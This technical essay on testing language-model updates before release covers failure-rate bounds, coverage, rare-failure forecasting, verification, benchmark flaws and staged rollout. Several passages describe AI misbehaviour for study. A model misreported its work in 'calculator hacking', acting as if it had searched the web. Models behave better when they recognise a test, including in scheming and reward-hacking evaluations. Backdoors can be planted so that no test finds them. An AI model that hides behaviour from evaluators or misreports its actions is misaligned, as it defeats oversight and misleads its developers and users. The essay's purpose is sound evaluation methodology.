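Developers can object that cases found by searching are unrepresentative. They can argue that a program that tries thousands of strange situations and keeps the worst will make any version of a model look bad, and that customers may never meet those situations. They are right that these cases don't show how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use. Anthropic says that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the instructions don't try to produce the behaviour that a given scale measures.

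The failures are still real. If the candidate reveals a customer's address in one confirmed conversation, the shop knows that this can happen and can look for the cause. If a single failure would do unacceptable harm, one confirmed case may be enough to stop the release. For a clumsy apology or a mistaken $5 refund, the shop also needs to know how often it will happen.

In principle, reweighting can supply that number. Let q(x) be the probability that the search tries scenario x and p(x) the probability that a customer produces it. If f(x) is 1 when the version fails and 0 when it passes, the failure rate in use is approximately

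(1/n) × Σᵢ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

for n scenarios drawn by the search. Scenarios that the search tries more often than customers do therefore count for less. Nobody knows these probabilities for individual conversations, but the shop can estimate them for broad types from its records. Suppose it searches 1,000 scenarios:

| Type of conversation | Scenarios searched | Failures | Share of real conversations |
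|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 500 | 100 | 1% |
| Unusual language | 400 | 20 | 3% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 96% |

The candidate failed in 12% of the searched scenarios. Weighted by real use, the estimate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.03 × 5% + 0.96 × 0% = 0.35%

This estimate has two weaknesses. The zero failure rate for ordinary conversations comes from only 100 of them. If the true rate there were 1%, the overall rate would be about 1.3%, nearly four times the estimate. The search favours difficult examples within each type, so a 20% failure rate on its examples of tool failures may be far above the rate on real ones. Reweighting by type cannot correct for that, or for situations missing from the search. It is safer to use the search to find which conditions cause failures, then measure the failure rate on a random sample of real conversations that meet those conditions.

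A search can also be biased against the candidate if it keeps only scenarios that the baseline passes and the candidate fails. It would find such scenarios even if the candidate were better overall. The developer can also search for failures that the update has repaired, using the same method, number of scenarios and amount of checking.

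## How much a passed suite can guarantee

Suppose an online shop's candidate model passes every case in its regression suite. The shop then knows that this version gave acceptable answers to these inputs, in these runs, under these settings and by this scoring rule. The result doesn't guarantee acceptable answers to messages outside the suite or, at temperatures above zero, to the same cases if they were run again.

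A claim about customers' conversations needs further assumptions. The cases must be a random sample of the conversations the claim covers. They must also be independent, and rewordings of the same message are not. The scoring rule must catch failures. Customers must get the version the shop tested, and it must behave for them as it did in the test. If all of this holds, the shop can work out how high the failure rate could still be after a clean run.

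### The 3/n bound

Let p be the share of conversations in which the candidate fails. Each random case passes with probability 1 − p, so

probability of no failures in n cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 cases with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million cases with no failures. One failure in n cases raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a team that accepts one failure and still wants a limit of 0.3% needs about 1,580 cases.

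The same reasoning gives the chance that a suite will hit a particular fault. Say the candidate issues a double refund in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random cases include at least one such conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The suite would miss the fault about nine times in ten, and a million conversations would then produce about 100 double refunds.

| Random cases, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses | Chance of hitting a fault that affects 1 input in 10,000 |
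|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 99.995% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | almost 100% |

A suite large enough to detect a drop of a few points in average accuracy can therefore be far too small to detect rare, serious failures. The bound also applies to comparisons, so if 1,000 random cases produce no negative flips, the negative flip rate is below about 0.3%.

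The 95% confidence level means that the procedure can mislead up to 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, about one in 20 runs of 1,000 cases will still show no failures. A developer who keeps submitting candidates will eventually get a clean run by chance. If 20 candidates each have a failure rate of 0.3% and each is tested on a fresh sample of 1,000 cases, the chance that at least one gets a clean run is 64%.

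### Why hand-picked cases do not support the bound

The calculation assumes that every case had a probability p of failing, the same as the failure rate among real customers. That assumption doesn't hold when a developer picks the cases by hand. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers write in Estonian and the candidate gives all of them wrong answers. The chance that 1,000 random conversations would miss this is about one in 600 million, but a developer who wrote all 1,000 cases in English would be certain to miss it.

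Cases taken from past failures are even less like a random sample. The developer has already fixed those faults and checked the fixes on the same cases, so a pass is expected. Hand-picked cases may well be harder than ordinary conversations, so it is reasonable to find a perfect score on them encouraging, but no formula can convert that judgement about the cases into a failure rate.

A random sample also stops supporting the bound once a developer has used it to improve the model. If 1,000 random conversations expose four failures and the developer fine-tunes the candidate until all four pass, rerunning the same conversations without a failure does not show that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The developer has to test the model on new random conversations to show that.

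In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say that test cases for ordinary software, too, must be statistically representative of the inputs in actual use. They add that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into one for another. A model that has had no failures on programmers' questions may therefore be much less reliable for a shop's customers.

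### The same limit in safety-critical software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 114 years.

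Developers also repair the faults they find, and statistical models can predict how reliability will grow as a result. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because the common ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

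Repairs can also add faults, so Littlewood and Strigini see no way to trust a repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure. The problem is worse for a language model, because fine-tuning it to stop granting wrongful refunds changes weights that its other answers depend on, and the cases it passed before the repair were tests of a different version.

They also calculate what failure-free testing shows to someone who begins with no knowledge of the program. After t₀ hours without a failure,

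probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. If we count conversations instead of hours, a shop whose model has passed all 1,000 test cases has an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000 conversations, and only about a 0.1% chance of getting through a million without one.

That starting point treats every failure rate as equally likely, which is pessimistic for a product that has worked well for years. Stronger initial beliefs give better results, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs rather than the test. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a product has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure essentially has to believe that before the test begins.

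The baseline's record doesn't justify such a belief, even if the baseline has handled ten million conversations without a serious failure and the candidate is only slightly altered. Engineers can rely on a machine's record when they replace one part, test the new part and leave the rest alone. A language model has no separate parts of this kind, so the shop can't tell which of the candidate's behaviours the old record still applies to. A history of successful updates helps only a little. If ten updates have all turned out well and the shop knows nothing else, a formula in the same article, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will too.

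Combining several imperfect programs gets round the limit only if they are known to fail independently. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, a majority vote is wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli show that confirming the independence means measuring how often the programs fail together, which takes as much testing as before. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every programmer. A language model may well share failures with a second model that checks it, particularly if both learned from similar text.

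Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They rejected the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the scoring of results had become more important.

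If a model judge detects only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean cases rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of clean cases can limit the rate of that kind. If it wrongly fails one good answer in 1,000, a run of three million cases will produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

### Coverage of neurons and of listed behaviours

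Random sampling ignores what happens inside the program. Software testers often also measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that a suite runs. This is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute that counts the network's individual units, its neurons:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

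*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding unusual behaviour even after the tests had activated every neuron (complete coverage). It also cites experiments in which 25 random inputs were enough for nearly 100% coverage. In three networks, however, the full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. These results are compatible because coverage depends on the network and on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated, which also makes a given percentage hard to interpret.

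Later measures are finer. One divides the range of values each neuron takes during training into sections and counts how many sections the test inputs reach. High scores on such measures have not proved to be a good sign either. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) concludes that high coverage does not indicate effective testing. The 2022 paper also cites earlier doubts about whether raising neuron coverage is a sensible goal.

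Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a test suite activates, can be complete even when the suite misses a fault. Suppose a fault appears only when neurons A and B are both active. A test that activates only A and another that activates only B cover both neurons without exposing the fault. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 such pairs, and a language model's features depend on combinations of far more than two neurons.

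Coverage of a declared list is easier to interpret. A shop can list 50 behaviours, or combinations of language and database state, and report how many of them it has tested. If it wants to show that the failure rate for each of the 50 is below 1%, it needs about 300 clean random cases per behaviour, or 15,000 in total. The list's own gaps then become the main weakness. If the listed behaviours account for a share c of real conversations, and the failure rate among those is at most r, then

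overall failure rate ≤ c × r + (1 − c)

With c = 97% and r = 0.3%, the limit is 3.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the 3% of conversations that nobody listed. Even unlimited testing of the listed behaviours could not bring it below 3%.

### Forecasting rare failures

Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to bridge this gap by getting more information from each query. They estimate its *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour. This distinguishes a query with a 1% chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, though both would probably pass a single test. They calculate the elicitation probability from the model's token probabilities for a specific harmful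 answer, or sample many answers and count the harmful ones.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest value that a tester would expect to find among n queries. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest values in the test and extend the curve to larger n. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a quarter with every further factor of ten:

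| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once might see no harmful answers. According to the forecast, a million queries would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 20 attempts.

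Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, was off by 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues' method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

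Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and they made up 34% of the new method's forecasts and 72% of the simpler method's. The new method did better at predicting what share of queries would exceed a given probability, with an average error of a factor of six or seven. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid shutdown, although those answers may not match what a model does in an open-ended task.

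These forecasts extend further than the 3/n bound because they rely on a stronger assumption. The bound holds for any distribution of failures, while the forecasts require the extreme end of the distribution to have a particular shape. Ten queries determine the curve, and the researchers give no margin of error for it. They tested it only on deployments up to 1,000 times the sample size, always with queries from the same source. The curve would not reflect a fault that depends on a phrase missing from the sample.

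*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a lower limit on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. The method searches for harmful answers by pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with harm, then adds up the probabilities that the unaltered model gives to the answers found. The sum is a lower limit because the search may miss other harmful answers. It is certain as long as the classifier labels the answers correctly, even when harmful answers are too rare for ordinary sampling to find. The method can prove that a candidate is dangerous on that prompt, but a low or zero sum does not show that it is safe.

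### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a model behaves correctly on every input in a defined set, such as all versions of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. A common approach is to work through the network, calculating the range of values each neuron could take for those inputs. If the final ranges rule out any wrong answer, the proof is complete.

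The ranges computed for each neuron tend to become too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, one layer copies it into two neurons, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the two separate ranges gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers such errors add up until the ranges no longer exclude anything. Better programs track how the neurons are related and split the set of inputs into smaller pieces, which takes much more computation.

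*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition whose problems used networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Competing teams and other researchers proposed the problems, and the largest networks may have been too big for any entrant's program to handle. The largest network classifies images, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. One set of problems used two transformers, which share the basic design of language models but had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The competing team that proposed them had cut them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers.

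Small-scale work on language models has begun. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops proofs for small neighbourhoods of inputs in models up to the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies only one behaviour at that size, closing quotation marks. The proof covers a component that the researchers built for the purpose, not the model's original mechanism, and it applies only to a declared set of inputs. The researchers found a counterexample outside that set. The proof also uses exact fractions, so it does not guarantee the same results on hardware that rounds.

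Even with larger proofs, the shop would still have the problem of stating what to prove. "No pixel changes by more than 1/255" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula that covers every message that amounts to an unjustified refund claim. Littlewood and Strigini similarly objected in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Proofs can also contain mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one.

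The shop can prevent some failures without proving anything about the model. If the refund database rejects a second payment on the same order, the assistant cannot refund an order twice, whatever it writes. Engineers can inspect that rule, and perhaps verify it, because it is ordinary code. This works for actions that must pass such a check, but it does not prevent bad advice about a lamp that gave someone an electric shock.

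### Planted behaviours that no practical test can find

Testing cannot find some carefully planted faults. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can add a hidden behaviour to any classifier using a digital signature, which lets software confirm who sent a message. The altered model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find a triggering input by querying the model, a tester would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no one can do in a feasible amount of time.

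A model could plausibly pass every test and still contain a backdoor, because there can be too many possible triggers to try. If the trigger were a random 128-bit code, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a year would have about a one in 10²² chance of finding it. For certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that remain undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. Their proofs depend on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography.

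The theorem rules out a general test that can certify any model, whoever made it, but ordinary regressions may still be detectable. A planted backdoor escapes detection because someone designed it not to activate on any input a tester could feasibly try. A side effect of fine-tuning has no secret key, and it often changes behaviour well beyond the fine-tuning task. Richter and colleagues found more toxic answers after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Dubiński and colleagues found that the triggers for hidden misalignment resembled the training data, so a tester who knew the data could guess them.

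Accidental faults can be so rare that a test suite of any practical size can miss them, but more random cases or a better search improves the chance of finding them. Extra testing does almost nothing to reveal a well-made backdoor, so a developer who starts from someone else's weights has to decide whether to trust the people who trained them.

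## Why test results may not carry over to use

A limit on the failure rate estimated from tests applies to customers only if the test cases resemble what customers write and the model behaves the same way in tests as in other conversations. Often neither is true, so a developer can measure everything correctly on a test suite and still release a version that serves customers worse.

### Reweighting the slices

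Developers write many test cases for the tasks that worry them and few for routine ones, so a suite's proportions rarely match real traffic. Suppose half of an online shop's 1,000 cases concern refunds, although four out of five customers only ask about an order:

| Slice | Share of suite | Share of real conversations | Baseline pass rate | Candidate pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
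| Complaints | 30% | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Order data | 20% | 80% | 95% | 91% |

The overall change is the sum of the changes in the slices, each multiplied by the slice's share:

on the suite: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × (−4) = +5.7 points

in real use: 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.7 points

The suite score rises from 83.0% to 88.7%, but the share of customers who get an acceptable answer falls from 92.0% to 90.3%, which is 17,000 more unacceptable answers per million conversations.

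The reweighted result is less precise because the slice with the most weight now has the fewest cases. If the two versions get different results on 10% of the 200 order-data cases, the 4-point drop in that slice has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The slice has a weight of 0.8, so the overall result has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is as large as the overall drop. With 2,000 order-data cases, that standard error would fall to about 0.6 points. The shop should write more order-data cases before it rejects the candidate.

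The shares also change over the year. The candidate is the better version whenever order questions make up less than about 65% of conversations, assuming refunds and complaints split the rest equally. Order questions could fall below that share in January, when people return presents.

### What a score measures

Correct weights don't help if a slice's score doesn't measure the behaviour the slice is named after. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that its score is evidence about what researchers want to measure, which may be as vague as "reasoning" or "safety". In the shop's suite, a complaint case passes if the assistant apologises and explains what happens next. A candidate that adds a stock apology to every answer could raise the score without treating customers any better.

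For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

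Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can calculate with large numbers. They also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON. They recommend testing formatting separately, so that a badly formatted answer doesn't count as poor reasoning.

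*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that come from the social sciences. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, which is *convergent validity*. They should also be less closely related to scores for other abilities, which is *discriminant validity*. The simplest mathematical model of this is

score on test j = λⱼ × ability + errorⱼ

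where λⱼ is the strength of the test's dependence on the ability and errorⱼ covers everything peculiar to that test. If the errors are unrelated, the scores can agree only because of the ability that the tests share.

The shop could compare its complaint scores with the share of customers who write again about the same problem. If the scores correlate more closely with answer length than with repeat complaints, the judge is probably rewarding length. Agreement between scores across many models is weaker evidence about a single update, because strong models tend to do well on most tests, but fine-tuning can change one score without changing a related one.

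### Reusing a suite

Even a valid score becomes misleading if developers keep selecting for it. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good candidates, each with a true pass rate of 85%, and any two of them get different results on 10% of 1,000 cases. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will typically be about 86.3%. On new cases, that candidate's score would fall back to 85%. With 100 candidates, the highest score would typically overstate the true pass rate by about 1.8 points.

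Training on similar cases can inflate the score much more. Fine-tuning a candidate on rewordings of the cases it failed may bring its score close to 100% but correct its responses to few of the many customer messages those cases represent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic accepts that tests predict behaviour in new situations less well if they closely resemble the model's training.

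A common defence is a *hidden test set*, which the people who train the model never see. The team chooses among its 20 candidates with an open suite and runs only the winner on the hidden set. But a hidden set becomes less useful over time, because every result that sends the team back to work reveals something about its contents. The team then has to refresh the set, and the new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. If the baseline scored 85% on last year's cases and the candidate scores 82% on this year's, the new cases may be harder. If the baseline is still available, the team can check by running it on the new cases. Otherwise, the team can keep some old cases in each new set for an approximate comparison, although developers have had the most time to tune for those cases.

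For many of its alignment tests, Anthropic generates several new prompts for each run, and it says it used none of these test scenarios in training. The public datasets it tests with contain *canary strings*, distinctive text that lets developers find a dataset and exclude it from training. For a regression test, the developer has to save each new set of prompts and run both versions of the model on it.

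Small repairs to a benchmark also affect whether its scores can be compared. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results for 484 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark of that name. In February 2026, Epoch substantially upgraded its scaffold, the program through which a model works on the problems. A higher score after that date may be partly due to the better scaffold.

### Two audits of SWE-bench

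SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in public Python projects, is a well-documented case of a benchmark that stopped being useful. OpenAI created it in 2024 and had three engineers check every problem. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the problems.

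OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the problem description. One test accepted only solutions with a function named get_annotation, a name that was not in the description.

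The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models had little room left to improve legitimately.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for memorisation of every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, but it does not estimate how much of the rise in scores came from memorisation.

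OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. If 30% are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have such lax tests that an incomplete repair passes. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered details that the prompt left out.

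One person's audit of the full set, in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That estimate doesn't count lax tests, which may explain some of the difference from OpenAI's figure of roughly 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

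A memorised problem can hide a regression, because the candidate may still reproduce the answer after losing the ability to solve the problem. The candidate is less likely to have memorised the shop's own cases, since the shop hasn't published them. But every run on a rented model sends those cases to the provider, so the shop should check whether the contract allows the provider to train on them.

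### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a is the share of test cases in which the model is aware, then

observed rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it recognises that it is being tested and in 10% when it does not. If it recognises 2% of test cases as tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If a new version recognises 20% of them, the observed rate falls to 8.2%, although neither underlying rate has changed. The developer would see an improvement, but the model would behave no better for customers. A rise in recognition can also hide a regression. If the new version misbehaved in 12% of the cases it did not recognise, up from 10%, the observed rate would still be 9.8%.

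To correct for this, a developer would need to know *a*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to measure awareness of being tested in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They showed transcripts of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked whether each was a test. They also had a monitor search the model's original reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test.

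| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Awareness stated in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% |

Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that the developer would reject, and reward hacking means exploiting faults in the scoring. The copy could identify nearly every conventional test, often from obvious features such as an exam-style question, but the model may not have thought about being tested while it worked. The share of transcripts with an explicit statement is a rough lower limit on a, and the share that the copy identified is a rough upper limit. For the scheming tests, a could therefore be anywhere from 27% to almost 100%, which is too wide a range to use for correcting a score.

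A model may recognise a test without saying so, so researchers can't solve this problem by keeping only the transcripts in which it doesn't mention one. Anthropic filtered transcripts this way for the main case studies in one of its audits, but called the filtering "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness.

Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 describes evaluation awareness as the biggest challenge for the company's alignment assessments, though it considers the problem adequately managed for that model. Anthropic ran most of its important tests both normally and while suppressing internal features that could lead the model to believe it was in a test. A large gap between the results would be a warning, but a small one is less informative because the suppression may not have worked completely. Anthropic also used the real system prompt and tools from its programming assistant, Claude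 Code, and filtered out unrealistic messages.

Anthropic had tested its automated audit on models that researchers had set up to misbehave. The audit rated four subtly misaligned variants of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than their baselines and found seven of ten planted quirks in an older model. These results are encouraging for regression testing, but all the models were weaker than Opus 4.6. Researchers had worked hard to hide the misbehaviour in only one of the company's main exercises, which used a still smaller model.

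METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and was less confident than Anthropic. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported signs that the model was aware of being evaluated and reasoned about how its outputs would be graded. These appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour.

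Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts, whereas the February report used only short descriptions of real work. It also wants some evidence from methods that don't need realistic tests, such as monitoring after release.

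Anthropic maintains in its August 2026 risk report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that it would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. In the formula, such a model could have a very low rate when it is aware of being tested and a much higher one when it is not. Experience with better-behaved models would then be a poor guide to how much awareness distorts the results.

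### Tests built from real traffic

Building tests from real conversations can make them harder to recognise as tests and give the suite a realistic mix of cases. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The candidate model then wrote the next answer. A grading model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates served as forecasts of misbehaviour after release. In a trial with GPT-5.2, a separate copy of the model labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

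The researchers compared forecasts for several GPT-5 models with their behaviour after release. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had answered them badly, predicted the direction in only seven, about as many as guessing would. The simulation can also find misbehaviour that nobody has listed. In a retrospective check, it exposed "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

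The forecasts were less reliable about the size of a rate. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation's error was smaller in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

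Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer might cancel some of this error by putting the baseline through the same simulation:

forecast for candidate = baseline's real rate × (candidate's simulated rate / baseline's simulated rate)

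This works only if the simulation distorts both versions in the same way.

Agents are harder to simulate because the files and services they used may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. A judge was then shown a real and a simulated transcript and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 11.6% without these aids. Another judge might notice differences that this one missed.

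Outside auditors rarely have access to recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The online shop, unlike outside auditors, can replay its own customers' messages if its privacy rules allow it. It should use recent ones because, in ChatGPT, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this.

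Even with real traffic, a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a fault that appears once in 10 million. Old conversations also contain only what customers asked of the old version. If the new version is the shop's first assistant that can examine photographs of damaged goods, the logs contain no requests with photographs to replay. The shop will have to write those test cases itself and watch what customers send when it first gives the new version to a small share of them.

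## Release decisions and what they missed

After running the regression suite, searching for edge cases and replaying old conversations, a developer still has to decide whether to release the candidate to customers. Developers usually make this decision in stages. Each stage exposes the candidate to something the earlier ones left out, and the later stages put more people at risk if it is faulty.

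### The stages of a release

An online shop would first run its regression suite offline to check whether the candidate model still shows the behaviours on the shop's list. In safety evaluations, people or programs then try to make the model do harm, for example by posing as a fraudster who wants refunds for goods he never bought.

In an expert trial, people who know the product well talk to the candidate model without a script. They can notice faults that no written criterion covers, such as forced cheerfulness. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The results are hard to express as numbers, which makes them easy to overrule.

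Up to this point, the developer or its testers have chosen every input. In a *canary release*, a small share of users gets the candidate first, and the developer watches for errors and complaints. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to the baseline or the candidate over the same period and compares the results. Without random assignment, the two groups may want different things, so a difference in results may not come from the update. A company may also stage a release by what the model is allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company gave its flagship model to a limited set of organisations before its paying users. OpenAI also planned to open its advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first.

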